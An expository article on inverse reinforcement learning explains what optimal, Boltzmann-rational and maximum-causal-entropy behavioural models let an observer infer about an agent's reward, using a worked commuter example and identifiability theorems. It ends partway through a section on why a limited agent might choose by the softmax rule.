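# Maximum-entropy and Boltzmann-rational models in reward inference: what they identify and how well they fit boundedly rational agents

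## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why a reward of zero explains everything

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. It represents the agent's aim as a reward, a number that scores each step the agent takes. Ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the inverse problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether watching an optimal controller is enough to recover the cost function it minimises. Economists took up their own versions in the 1970s.

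Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the agent turns its reward into actions. The simplest assumption is that the agent acts perfectly, but then a reward of zero explains any behaviour, because every action is equally good for an agent that cares about nothing. Most current methods therefore assume some noise in the agent's choices, so that better actions are more likely but not certain. Whether that assumption leads to the true reward depends on how real agents choose with limited time, attention and knowledge.

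### States, actions and values

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent acting step by step in a world where the next state depends only on the current state and action. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ.

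Suppose a commuter has a discount factor of γ = 0.9. From Home, the commuter can take the north line to North station or the south line to South station, and both rides earn 0. At North station, two buses run to the Office, and each earns 5. At South station, a fast train to the Office earns 5.5 and a slow, crowded one earns 0. Once at the Office, the commuter stays there and has two ways to pass the time, both of which earn 0.

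A policy π is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The Q-function Q*(s,a) is the total discounted reward the agent gets by taking action a now and acting optimally ever after:

Q*(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s') + γ · max over a' of Q*(s',a') ]

where E averages over the possible next states. For the commuter at Home, the south line has a Q-value of 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95 and the north line 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q-value, so a perfect commuter goes south and boards the fast train.

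### The inverse problem

An observer knows the map, the transitions and the discount factor, and sees the commuter's policy, but doesn't know the reward R and wants to infer it. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) brought this problem into machine learning, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms for it.

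A copied policy can fail when the circumstances that produced it change. If the rail company lets the fast train deteriorate, a copy of the old policy still sends the commuter south. Someone who knows the rewards can work out that the commuter will switch once the train is worth less than 5. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's critique of econometric models, which holds that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules forecasts the effects of a new policy badly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives an example from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation over time, so past sales contain almost no evidence about what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax and then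 simulated other rates.

The same holds for assisting people. Rawat and Rust also describe a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16 to 24%. But many applications can work with a false reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the aim is to imitate a demonstrator, the inferred preferences need not be the real ones as long as they help with the imitation. A false reward becomes a problem when the aim is to learn what the agent actually wants.

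### Zero fits everything, and so does much else

Suppose the observer assumes that the agent is optimal. Then:

If R = 0 everywhere, then Q*(s,a) = 0 for every state and action. All actions in a state therefore have the same Q-value, so every policy is optimal.

This is the zero-reward degeneracy. Any constant reward c also makes every policy optimal, since every Q-value then equals c/(1 − γ). Some rewards that vary do the same. If the commuter gets a reward of 9 for riding the south line, −10 for leaving South station by either train, and 0 for everything else, the trip south is worth 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. That is the same as the trip north, so every policy is optimal. Skalse and Abate call a reward trivial when it gives all policies the same expected return, and many rewards besides zero are trivial.

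Amin and Singh (2016) observe in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that zero remains a solution however many environments the observer watches the agent in. They also point out that a zero-reward agent may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with real goals, so an algorithm that could always recognise a zero-reward agent would have to misjudge some other agents. Their definition of success does not require the algorithm to identify a zero-reward agent correctly.

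It would be tempting to strike out the trivial rewards by hand and carry on. But the non-trivial ones are just as plentiful. Hold the commuter's other rewards fixed, and the fast train could be worth 5.01 or five million: the optimal policy is the same. Watching a perfect agent yields only inequalities. Ng and Russell worked out the full set for rewards that depend only on the state, and Amin and Singh restate the result. Write R as a list with one number per state, P_π for the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and P_a for the matrix under action a. The policy is optimal exactly when

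(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each state when the agent follows its policy, so the condition requires the policy to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. A reward of zero satisfies it trivially. Doubling a solution or adding two solutions gives another solution.

Some of this freedom is harmless. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying a state reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Other differences between rewards matter when the environment changes. In their maze example, an agent always takes a shortest route to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a second square y is too, and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest route allows it. Both rewards produce the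 same behaviour in that maze, but they produce different behaviour if the walls are moved so that x is far away and y is close.

Any deterministic policy is also optimal under a reward that gives the agent 1 whenever it does what the observer saw it do, and 0 otherwise. This reward, a variant of an example in Cao and colleagues, is not trivial in Skalse and Abate's sense. But as an account of motives it amounts to the claim that the agent likes doing what it does, and it is useless for predicting anything new.

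*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all the rewards that fit an optimal agent's behaviour, including rewards that depend on the action and the next state. It assumes that the agent takes every optimal action with positive probability, so any action it never takes is suboptimal. Each matching reward can be built by first assigning every state s a value Ψ(s), which can be any number. For each action the agent takes in s, the reward is set so that the expected reward plus the expected discounted Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s). For every other action, the reward can be anything that keeps this sum below Ψ(s).

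This stricter assumption rules out a reward of zero in most cases, because an agent with zero reward would have to use every action. But it barely narrows the observer's other options. The shortfall can be arbitrarily small, so a reward very close to zero still fits the behaviour, as does the one in which the fast train is worth five million.

### Choosing the widest margin

To resolve this ambiguity, Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from all the rewards that make the observed policy optimal, the one that separates it most sharply from the alternatives. In Amin and Singh's version, the observer adds up the gap in Q-value between the observed action and the next best over all states, subtracts a penalty for large rewards, and finds the reward within fixed bounds that maximises the result. This is a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly.

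In the commuter example, the inferred reward depends on a penalty that the observer chose. Suppose the observer knows that only the four onward services carry reward, each between 0 and 10, and that the commuter always happens to pick the first bus when at North station. With a penalty of 0.05 per unit of reward, the rule assigns 10 to the fast train, 10 to the first bus and 0 to the second. With a penalty of 0.5, it assigns 0 to the first bus as well. Both answers fit the observed policy perfectly, but neither matches the true rewards, since the buses are worth 5 each.

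Amin and Singh tested the margin rule on 100 random 10-by-10 mazes, with ten penalty settings for each. In every maze, one square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had 0. Even with the best combination of maze and penalty setting, the inferred reward was off by more than 5, half the full range of the rewards, on at least one square, although the rule was given the agent's entire policy.

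So the margin rule returns one reward because its designer added a preference among possible rewards, and nothing in the behaviour supports that preference. Rawat and Rust report that Ramachandran and Amir made the preference explicit by showing that the margin method picks the most probable reward for an observer who believed beforehand that most rewards lie near zero. They also report an objection from Brian Ziebart and colleagues that the rule requires the demonstration to be clearly better than every alternative, when real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes plainly suboptimal.

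### Three behavioural models

That objection is a reason to change the assumption about the agent. A behavioural model is an assumed rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and reward inference uses this rule to infer the reward function from the policy. Skalse and Abate find that most of the IRL literature relies on three such models.

The optimality model is the one used so far. The agent takes only actions with the highest Q-value:

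π(a|s) > 0 only if Q*(s,a) = max over a' of Q*(s,a')

The Boltzmann-rational model, which Ramachandran and Amir used in 2007, makes the probability of an action grow exponentially with its Q-value:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s,a')), summing over all actions a'

This formula is the softmax function. The inverse temperature β sets how noisy the agent's choices are. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows its choices get closer to optimal.

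The maximum causal entropy model, due to Ziebart, changes what the agent is after. The agent maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus, λ times the entropy of its own choice at each step, where entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. The best policy for this goal is again a softmax, with λ = 1/β, but of a different quantity:

π(a|s) = exp(Q_soft(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q_soft(s,a')/λ)

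Q_soft(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s') + γ λ log Σ exp(Q_soft(s',a')/λ) ]

The soft Q-function replaces the maximum in the ordinary Q-function with a smoothed maximum, which is larger when several actions are nearly as good as the best one.

The two noisy models therefore differ in how the agent values its future. A Boltzmann-rational agent values each action as if it would act perfectly from the next step on, but it chooses noisily at the next step too. Rawat and Rust describe this as treating random choice as an error in optimisation. A maximum causal entropy agent takes its later randomness into account, and it favours states where a random choice loses little reward.

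With β = λ = 1, a Boltzmann-rational commuter takes the south line 61% of the time, because its value is 4.95 and the north line's is 4.5. A maximum causal entropy commuter takes it only 46% of the time. Either bus will do at North station, while the wrong train at South station earns nothing. The smoothed maximum gives North station extra value for having two good options, which outweighs the fast train's higher reward. Suppose an observer saw the 46% and wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, with a reward of 5 for the buses and 0 for the rides from Home. The observer would estimate the fast train's reward at about 4.8 and wrongly conclude that the commuter prefers the buses.

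Skalse and Abate use a similar pair of train routes to argue that the entropy bonus may capture a real feature of how people choose. A person might well take a slightly slower direct train over a faster journey that fails if they miss one connection. They offer this as a plausible picture of a boundedly rational agent, one that pursues its goals with limited computation, attention, foresight or knowledge. The formulas fit that description only loosely. To follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, an agent must know the value of every action assuming it acts optimally afterwards. Finding those values is the hardest part of the problem, yet the rule applies the agent's limits only to the final choice.

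In both noisy models, how often an agent chooses each action gives the observer information about its reward. Under either model, an agent with zero reward and the same number of actions in every state would choose all its actions equally often, so a commuter who takes one train more often than another cannot be indifferent. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues define a reward as identifiable from a policy up to a set of changes when two rewards produce the same policy if and only if one of those changes turns one reward into the other. The definition assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly, so watching the agent for longer in the same environment would not remove any remaining ambiguity. Some of that ambiguity may not matter, because an observer who only wants an optimal policy for that environment can use any reward that has the same optimal policies there as the true reward.

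Identifiability also assumes that the behavioural model is correct. If an agent does not follow the softmax rule, the inference will often still return a definite reward, and the commuter's 46% shows how wrong that reward can be. We therefore need to find out how much of the reward the noise assumption determines when it is true, and whether it is true of agents with limited time, attention and foresight.

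## What the entropy assumption rules out and what it leaves open

Suppose an agent faces the same three options over and over, and its choice has no effect on what comes next. An observer counts its choices and finds that it takes the options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Every option leads to the same future, so the options differ in value only by their rewards. Both noisy models then make the probability of an option proportional to exp(R/λ). Dividing one probability by another and taking the logarithm gives

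R(a) − R(b) = λ log( π(a) / π(b) )

With λ = 1, the first option's reward is log 3.5 = 1.25 higher than the second's and log 7 = 1.95 higher than the third's. An estimate of the larger gap from 1,000 observed choices would have a standard error of about 0.11.

A reward of zero for every option cannot produce these choices, because the agent would then take each option a third of the time. An optimal agent with the same rewards would take the first option every time, so an observer would learn only that it is the best. The observer can infer the size of the gaps between the rewards only because this agent sometimes chooses a worse option.

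The same calculation works for the commuter at South station, where both trains lead to the Office. An optimal commuter would behave the same whether the fast train was worth 5.01 or five million. With λ = 1 and a true reward of 5.5, a noisy commuter boards the slow train on about one visit in 246, since exp(5.5) is about 245. If the reward were five million, the commuter would in practice never board it. An observer who sees the 1-in-246 rate can therefore conclude that the fast train earns 5.5 more than the slow one.

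### From one choice to a sequence of choices

When choices have consequences, the probability of an action depends on both its immediate reward and the future it leads to. Cao and colleagues worked out how far an observer can separate these two influences for a maximum causal entropy agent.

Let V(s) be the most the agent can expect from state s onwards, counting both discounted reward and the entropy bonus. Write R(s,a) for the reward averaged over possible next states. Then Q_soft(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[V(s')]. In state s, the agent picks probabilities m(a) for its actions so as to maximise

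Σ m(a) [ Q_soft(s,a) − λ log m(a) ]

since entropy is the average of −log m(a). To find the best probabilities, define

L(s) = λ log Σ exp( Q_soft(s,a)/λ ) and π(a|s) = exp( (Q_soft(s,a) − L(s))/λ )

The definition of L(s) makes the probabilities π(a|s) sum to one. It also means that Q_soft(s,a) = L(s) + λ log π(a|s), and substituting this into the agent's objective turns it into

L(s) − λ Σ m(a) log( m(a) / π(a|s) )

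The sum in this expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between m and π. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. So the agent does best by choosing m = π, and it then gets exactly L(s), which must therefore be V(s):

V(s) = λ log Σ exp( (R(s,a) + γE[V(s')])/λ )

This is the soft Bellman equation. The definition of π now gives the reward in terms of the policy:

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[V(s')] + V(s)

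The observer knows the policy, the transitions, γ and λ, but not V. Cao and colleagues' main theorem is that any function can take V's place. Choose any number v(s) for each state, and the reward

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s')] + v(s)

produces the observed policy and has v as its value function. No other reward produces that policy.

The derivation above shows that every reward that produces the policy has this form. For the converse, we substitute this reward into the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation, with v in place of V. The terms in γE[v(s')] cancel, leaving v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s). This equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to one, so v solves the equation.

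It remains to show that nothing else does. Let V be any solution and let g = (V − v)/λ. The equation then becomes

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp( γE[g(s')] )

The right-hand side is an average, so g(s) cannot exceed γ times the largest value of g. At the state where g is largest, this gives max g ≤ γ max g, which is impossible for a positive maximum when γ is below 1. By the same argument, g cannot have a negative minimum, so g is zero everywhere.

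The theorem requires every action to have positive probability, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A softmax agent always satisfies this, but some actions may never appear in a finite record of its behaviour. Skalse and Abate expect that most sensible algorithms would treat an action that never occurs as a rare one. The action's inferred reward then depends on how rare the algorithm assumes it is. With λ = 1, assuming a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand lowers the inferred reward by 6.9.

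Economists had a version of this result well before machine learning researchers did. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, the agent always takes the best action, but its rewards include random shocks that the observer cannot see. With a suitable distribution of shocks, these models are mathematically the same as maximum-entropy models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that both reduce to a soft Bellman equation with a softmax policy.

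### One free number for every state

With n states and k actions, a reward R(s,a) consists of nk numbers. The policy provides n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The remaining n free numbers are the values v(s).

Take an agent with two states, s1 and s2, and let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. In s1 it stays 20% of the time and goes to s2 80% of the time. Once in s2 it remains there for ever, with only one action available. The theorem gives

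R(stay) = log 0.2 + 0.1 v(s1)

R(go) = log 0.8 + v(s1) − 0.9 v(s2)

R(s2) = 0.1 v(s2)

If v is zero in both states, staying earns −1.61, going earns −0.22 and each step in s2 earns 0. If v(s2) is 10 instead, staying still earns −1.61, but going earns −9.22 and each step in s2 earns 1. Under the first reward function, the agent goes to s2 because the penalty for going is smaller than the penalty for staying, while under the second it accepts a large penalty to reach a state that rewards it forever. The behaviour is exactly the same because the discounted value of reaching s2, 0.9 × 10 = 9, offsets the extra penalty for going.

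When v is zero everywhere, the reward is λ times the logarithm of the policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this as a particularly simple member of the set of compatible rewards. As an account of motives, though, it is the noisy counterpart of a reward function that rewards an optimal agent for doing whatever the observer saw it do. Every state has the same value, so the agent has no reason to look ahead, and the entropy assumption does not rule out explaining apparent planning as a preference for particular actions.

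The policy determines the reward gap between two actions that lead to the same place, as with the two trains. If the actions lead to different places, the reward gap can't be separated from the values of those places. For example, an observer can't tell whether the commuter enjoys the fast train or the ride to the station it leaves from.

### What indifference looks like

With a reward of zero, the model now predicts one particular policy in each environment, and that policy need not be uniform. In the two-state example, a maximum causal entropy agent with zero reward stays in s1 83.5% of the time. Both states give zero reward, but the agent has a choice at every step in s1 and none in s2, so staying lets it keep collecting the entropy bonus. With zero rewards, V(s2) = 0 and V(s1) solves V = log(exp(0.9V) + 1), which gives about 1.80. The probability of staying is therefore exp(0.9V − V)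 = exp(−0.18) = 0.835.

A Boltzmann-rational agent with zero reward stays 50% of the time, because both of its Q-values are zero. The two models therefore predict different behaviour from an indifferent agent. If an agent stays 83.5% of the time, an observer who assumes maximum causal entropy can explain this without attributing any preferences to the agent. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality, and sets the rewards for going and for s2 to zero, infers that the agent receives a reward of 0.16 each time it stays.

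The disagreement disappears when every state has the same number of actions, since each state then allows the same future entropy. Giving s2 a second way of doing nothing, like the commuter's two ways of passing time at the Office, would lower the 83.5% to 50%. Which behavior counts as indifference under the maximum causal entropy model therefore depends partly on how the observer lists the available actions, even when the extra actions change nothing.

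Both models treat the other trivial rewards exactly as they treat zero, so evidence against zero is evidence against all of them.

### The ranking of all policies

Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the state and action. They prove that, under either noisy model, the policy determines the reward except for two kinds of change.

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of states. Cao and colleagues' formula leaves this freedom because replacing one choice of v with another changes the reward by such a term, averaged over next states, with Φ equal to minus the change in v. The trivial reward that gave the commuter 9 for riding the south line and −10 for leaving South station is potential shaping applied to a zero reward, with Φ = 10 at South station and 0 elsewhere.

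Next-state redistribution changes how the reward depends on the next state while keeping its average for each state and action. Suppose the bus from North station arrives on time half the days and late on the others. One commuter gets a reward of 5 either way, and another gets 10 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. Both have the same expected reward, so they act the same way. Their behaviour can't show whether they care about punctuality, because neither can affect when the bus arrives. Redistribution therefore adds many rewards that fit the same policy. With ten states and four actions, a reward that depends on the next state has 400 values, counting impossible transitions, and the policy determines 30 combinations of them.

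The proof for Boltzmann rationality turns on a property of the softmax. Adding the same constant to every action's value in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, and no other change does. So the policy reveals Q* up to one constant per state. Subtracting the value of the best action removes that constant and leaves the advantage, which is how much worse each action is than the best one:

Q*(s,a) − max over b of Q*(s,b) = λ log( π(a|s) / max over b of π(b|s) )

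The policy therefore fixes the advantages exactly, and the advantages fix the reward up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution.

Both models leave the same kinds of freedom, but they lead to different rewards. Set the rewards for going and for s2 to zero in the two-state example, and suppose again that the agent goes 80% of the time. The reward for staying is then −1.39 under Boltzmann rationality and −1.59 under maximum causal entropy. A maximum causal entropy agent gains from keeping its options open, so the reward for staying must be lower for it to leave that often.

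Neither kind of change affects how policies compare in the environment where the observer watched the agent. Redistribution doesn't change any policy's expected return. Potential shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ of the starting state, because the γΦ(s') added at one step cancels the −Φ(s) added at the next. In the two-state example, going at once yields 15.87 more in total than staying forever, whichever v the observer picks.

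So a noisy policy determines how all policies, including those the agent never follows, rank by expected reward without the entropy bonus. The maximum causal entropy commuter took the south line only 46% of the time, but an observer using the right model would still conclude that going south and catching the fast train is the best plan.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identification result for maximum causal entropy from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones. In this setting, the reward is identified only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes in situations that the agent reaches with probability zero.

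### Optimal agents that use every best action

An optimal policy does not determine this ranking of policies, except when there is one state with two actions. Skalse and Abate prove this by counting. With n states and k actions, there are only (2^k − 1)^n ways to specify which actions are best in each state, but there are infinitely many rankings of policies, so some rewards must have the same best actions but rank policies differently.

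For the agent with three options, the inferred rewards are 0, −1.25 and −1.95, measured relative to the best option. Tossing a coin between the first and third options yields −0.97 on average, which is better than always taking the second. If the second option's reward were −0.5 instead, always taking it would be better than the coin toss. An optimal agent takes the first option in both cases, so its choices can't reveal which of the two rewards the second option has.

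Assuming optimality instead of noise can also rule out a reward of zero, depending on how the agent chooses among optimal actions. If an agent uses every optimal action, which Skalse and colleagues call maximally supportive, and leaves some action unused, its reward cannot be zero. The differences in value between its actions can still be arbitrarily small.

Skalse and Abate treat the exact probabilities among the best actions as uninformative, since an optimal agent may break ties in any way. Under that convention, an observer who sees the 70%, 20% and 10% must conclude that all three options are equally good, even though the agent takes one of them seven times as often as another. A zero reward therefore fits again.

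A stronger assumption is that an optimal agent mixes evenly over its best actions. A reward of zero everywhere then predicts that the agent chooses each of the three options a third of the time, so choice frequencies of 70%, 20% and 10% rule it out. They also rule out every other reward, because an even mixture can only give 100% to one option, 50% to each of two or a third to each of three. Excluding the zero reward for uneven behaviour therefore doesn't by itself require softmax noise. The softmax allows some reward to fit the uneven behaviour and provides a rule for turning choice frequencies into differences in reward.

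With any other rule for breaking ties, an observer learns even less from an optimal policy. Suppose a commuter always takes the first bus at North station when the two buses are equally good. The observer can't tell this commuter from one for whom the second bus is worse, even though the two have different sets of optimal policies. Skalse and Abate prove that every optimal model except the maximally supportive one has this problem.

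### Choosing one reward from the set

An observer who wants a single reward has to add a restriction or a convention. Economists often set the reward of one action to zero in every state, as John Rust did in his model of when to replace an engine. In the two-state example, the inferred reward depends on which action the observer sets to zero. The table lists five rewards that all produce the same 20% and 80% under maximum causal entropy.

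| What the observer fixes | Staying in s1 | Going to s2 | Each step in s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v is 0 in both states | −1.61 | −0.22 | 0 |
| v is 0 in s1 and 10 in s2 | −1.61 | −9.22 | 1 |
| Going and s2 earn 0 | −1.59 | 0 | 0 |
| Staying and s2 earn 0 | 0 | 15.87 | 0 |
| Both actions in s1 earn 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.76 |

The agent may dislike staying, enjoy the act of leaving or enjoy being in s2. The convention decides which of these the observer reports.

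Sometimes the observer has a real reason to restrict the reward, such as knowing that it depends only on the state. Staying and going must then earn the same, which leaves only the last row, up to a constant added to all the rewards. Cao and colleagues give a condition for this to work when transitions are deterministic. Two states are linked if some state, possibly one of the two, leads to either of them depending on the action. The restriction identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states. It fails for an agent that alternates between day and night whatever it does, because adding c to the reward by day and subtracting c/γ by night doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

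The assumption that reward depends only on the state can also be false. With three or more actions per state, the policy generally imposes more equations than there are unknowns, so often no state reward fits. The observer can then discover the mistake, which isn't possible when the assumption is instead that one action's reward is zero.

A known deadline can also help identify the reward. Cao and colleagues extend a result by Kim and colleagues about agents whose reward stays the same over time but who stop at a fixed date. At the last step the agent has no later choice to plan for, so if the reward for the final state is known, the choice probabilities reveal the differences in immediate reward between actions. One step earlier, the probabilities also reflect the value of the last step, and comparing the two steps separates immediate reward from future value. This determines the reward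 up to a constant if the agent's actions are varied enough and it can reach every state in the same number of steps. Observing agents with the same reward in sufficiently different environments can also determine the reward up to a constant.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) propose a least-squares convention in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*. From all the rewards that fit, they pick the one with the smallest average square, weighting each state and action by how often it occurs in the agent's long-run behaviour. For the agent with three options, this sets the weighted average reward to zero and gives rewards of 0.45, −0.81 and −1.50. The convention only decides where to put the zero, so the gaps are still 1.25 and 1.95.

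Because there is now a definite target, they can prove how quickly an estimate approaches it. Their procedure estimates the policy from the agent's recorded choices, takes its logarithm, and removes the part that a choice of v could account for. The squared error falls roughly as N^(−2b/(2b+d)), where N is the number of observations, d is the number of dimensions of the state, and b measures how smoothly the soft Q-function varies. With d = 4 and b = 2, halving the squared error takes about four times as much data. They also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on N for estimating compatible rewards when v is given, so the slow rate is not just a weakness of their method.

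This does not show that the agent's true reward is the smallest one that fits. Belomestny and colleagues describe their reward as a representative of the compatible set and do not claim to have removed the ambiguity. The convention is the observer's preference, like Ng and Russell's penalty on large rewards. The weighting also limits where the convention applies. The two-state agent eventually spends all its time in s2, so its long-run behaviour gives no weight to s1, the only state where it makes a choice.

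### The unknown scale and the limit of no noise

All of this assumes that the observer knows λ. If λ is unknown, the observer can recover only R/λ, or equivalently βR, from the policy, up to the changes above. Doubling both the reward and λ doubles every soft Q-value and leaves the softmax unchanged. Under Boltzmann rationality, doubling the reward while halving β also leaves the policy unchanged. The agent with three options could have gaps of 1.25 and 1.95 with λ = 1, or 12.5 and 19.5 with λ = 10, so the observer can't separate how much it cares about the options from how carefully it chooses.

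This is harmless in many applications. Skalse and Abate show that assuming the wrong β or λ only rescales the inferred reward, and multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the ranking of policies. But setting λ = 1 for everyone measures each person's reward in units of that person's own noise, so an observer can't use the inferred numbers to compare how much two people care about something without knowing how noisy each of them is.

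The zero-reward degeneracy returns as the assumed noise goes to zero. If the observed 70%, 20% and 10% stay fixed while the observer assumes a smaller λ, the inferred gaps shrink. At λ = 0.01 they are 0.0125 and 0.0195, because an agent with so little noise would vary its choices this much only if the options were nearly equal. In Cao and colleagues' formula, the term λ log π(a|s) disappears as λ goes to zero, leaving v(s) − γE[v(s')], which gives exactly the trivial rewards, including zero.

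If the reward stays fixed while the agent becomes less noisy, the agent eventually chooses the worse options too rarely for an observer to estimate the reward gaps. At β = 10, an agent with gaps of 1.25 and 1.95 takes the second option about once in 276,000 choices and the third about once in 282 million. The policy still determines the gaps in principle at every finite β, but an observer with a few thousand choices sees only the first option and can tell that it is best, but not by how much.

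In this limit, how the policy divides probability among tied actions depends on the model. Belomestny and colleagues describe the softmax policy as approaching an even mixture over the best actions. That is true of Boltzmann rationality, where tied actions have exactly equal Q-values. But a maximum causal entropy agent with zero reward in the two-state example still stays 83.5% of the time, however small λ is, because there are no reward differences to offset even a tiny entropy bonus. The limiting policy of this model can therefore favor some tied actions over others when the reward does not.

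If an agent's noise is large enough to observe, the relative sizes of the reward gaps don't depend on λ. The second option lies 64% of the way from the best option to the worst, whether the gaps are 1.25 and 1.95 or ten times that. But the 64% depends on the exponential in the softmax. If the agent instead chose each option in proportion to its reward, the same frequencies would imply rewards in the ratio 7 to 2 to 1, and the second option would lie 83% of the way from the best to the worst.

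## Why a limited agent might choose by the softmax rule

If an agent chooses three options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, the rewards an observer infers depend on the exponential in the softmax, so the exponential needs a justification. Researchers have derived it in several ways, which differ in what the noise represents.

The psychologist Duncan Luce gave the most abstract derivation in 1959. His choice axiom is that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Someone who orders tea twice as often as coffee would still do so after the café added juice to the menu. Each option can then be given a positive weight w by comparing it with one fixed option, and the probability of choosing option a is w(a) / Σ w(b), where the sum is over all available options b.

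Choosing in proportion to reward satisfies this axiom too. To get the exponential, we also need to assume that adding the same amount to every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Proportional choice violates this assumption. With rewards of 7, 2 and 1, adding 10 to each would change the probabilities from 70%, 20% and 10% to 42.5%, 30% and 27.5%. The probabilities stay the same only if, for each c, the ratio w(R + c)/w(R) is the same for every R, and the only continuous weights with that property are multiples of exp(βR). These assumptions describe a pattern that choices might follow, but they don't explain why a limited agent would follow it.

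### Not knowing how the agent chooses

Brian Ziebart's derivation starts from what the observer knows. Suppose a commuter has routes of 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and the observer knows only that the average trip takes 24 minutes. The commuter would have that average by taking the 20-minute route 80% of the time and the 40-minute route 20%, or by taking the 20-minute route 60% of the time and the 30-minute route 40%. Ziebart applied the physicist Edwin Jaynes's principle of choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the data, because this adds the fewest assumptions.

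Let U(a) be the value of option a and c the average value that the distribution must match. We look for the stationary point of

−Σ p(a) log p(a) + β( Σ p(a)U(a) − c ) + μ( Σ p(a) − 1 )

where β and μ are the Lagrange multipliers for the two constraints. Setting the derivative with respect to p(a) to zero gives

−log p(a) − 1 + βU(a) + μ = 0

so p(a) is proportional to exp(βU(a)). With U equal to minus the travel time, the commuter's probabilities are 68%, 24% and 8%, and β is 0.106. Inverse reinforcement learning interprets the multiplier as a reward, so each minute of travel costs this commuter 0.106. If the observer knows the averages of several features, such as time, price and walking distance, each feature gets its own multiplier.

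For sequences of choices, the constraints apply to the discounted totals of the features. Rawat and Rust explain that Ziebart's first version, from 2008, maximised the entropy of whole paths, which included randomness in the environment as well as in the agent's choices. This biased the model towards taking risks. The 2010 version maximises only the entropy of the choices, which gives the maximum causal entropy model. Maximum likelihood gives the same reward weights, because the likelihood is highest where the model's expected feature totals equal the observed ones.

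This derivation determines what an observer should guess, but the commuter may choose quite differently. If the commuter splits trips 60–40 between the quicker routes, the 8% it predicts for the slowest is wrong. The argument also weakens as the observer learns more. An observer who already knows the 70%, 20% and 10% has no distribution left to guess. That observer still needs a reason, which has to come from the agent, to interpret the logarithm of the odds as a difference in reward.

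Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, or settling for a good enough option instead of searching for the best, seems like a possible explanation for softmax choice. If "good enough" means that the expected reward falls short of the best by ε, the same Lagrangian gives a softmax whose β depends on ε. For the agent with rewards of 0, −1.25 and −1.95, a shortfall of 0.445 corresponds to β = 1, and the agent chooses the three options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. A shortfall of 1.07 corresponds to β = 0, or choosing at random.

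But Simon's agent typically examines options one at a time and takes the first that passes a threshold. With a threshold of −1.5 and a random order of search, it would take each of the first two options half the time and never take the third. The softmax with the same average reward predicts 59% and 25% for the first two and 16% for the third. The softmax comes from maximizing entropy subject to a required average reward, and maximizing entropy again reflects the observer's ignorance of how the agent meets that requirement.

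### Paying for thought

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, model the limit as part of the agent. They give the example of an antelope that must choose which way to flee. A predator would probably eat it before it could compare every path. Their agent starts from a default policy p0, which is how it would act without deliberating, and must use information-processing resources to depart from it.

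Three assumptions determine the formula for the resources an agent needs to make an event certain. The amount depends only on the event's probability, less probable events require more, and the amounts for two successive steps add up. If f(p) is the amount for an event with probability p, additivity requires f(pq) = f(p) + f(q), so f must be a logarithm: f(p) = −(1/β) log p. Similarly, squeezing a gas molecule in a box into a fraction p of the volume at constant temperature takes work proportional to −log p.

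The agent then chooses p to maximise

Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log( p(a)/p0(a) )

and the solution is

p(a) = p0(a) exp(βU(a)) / Σ p0(b) exp(βU(b))

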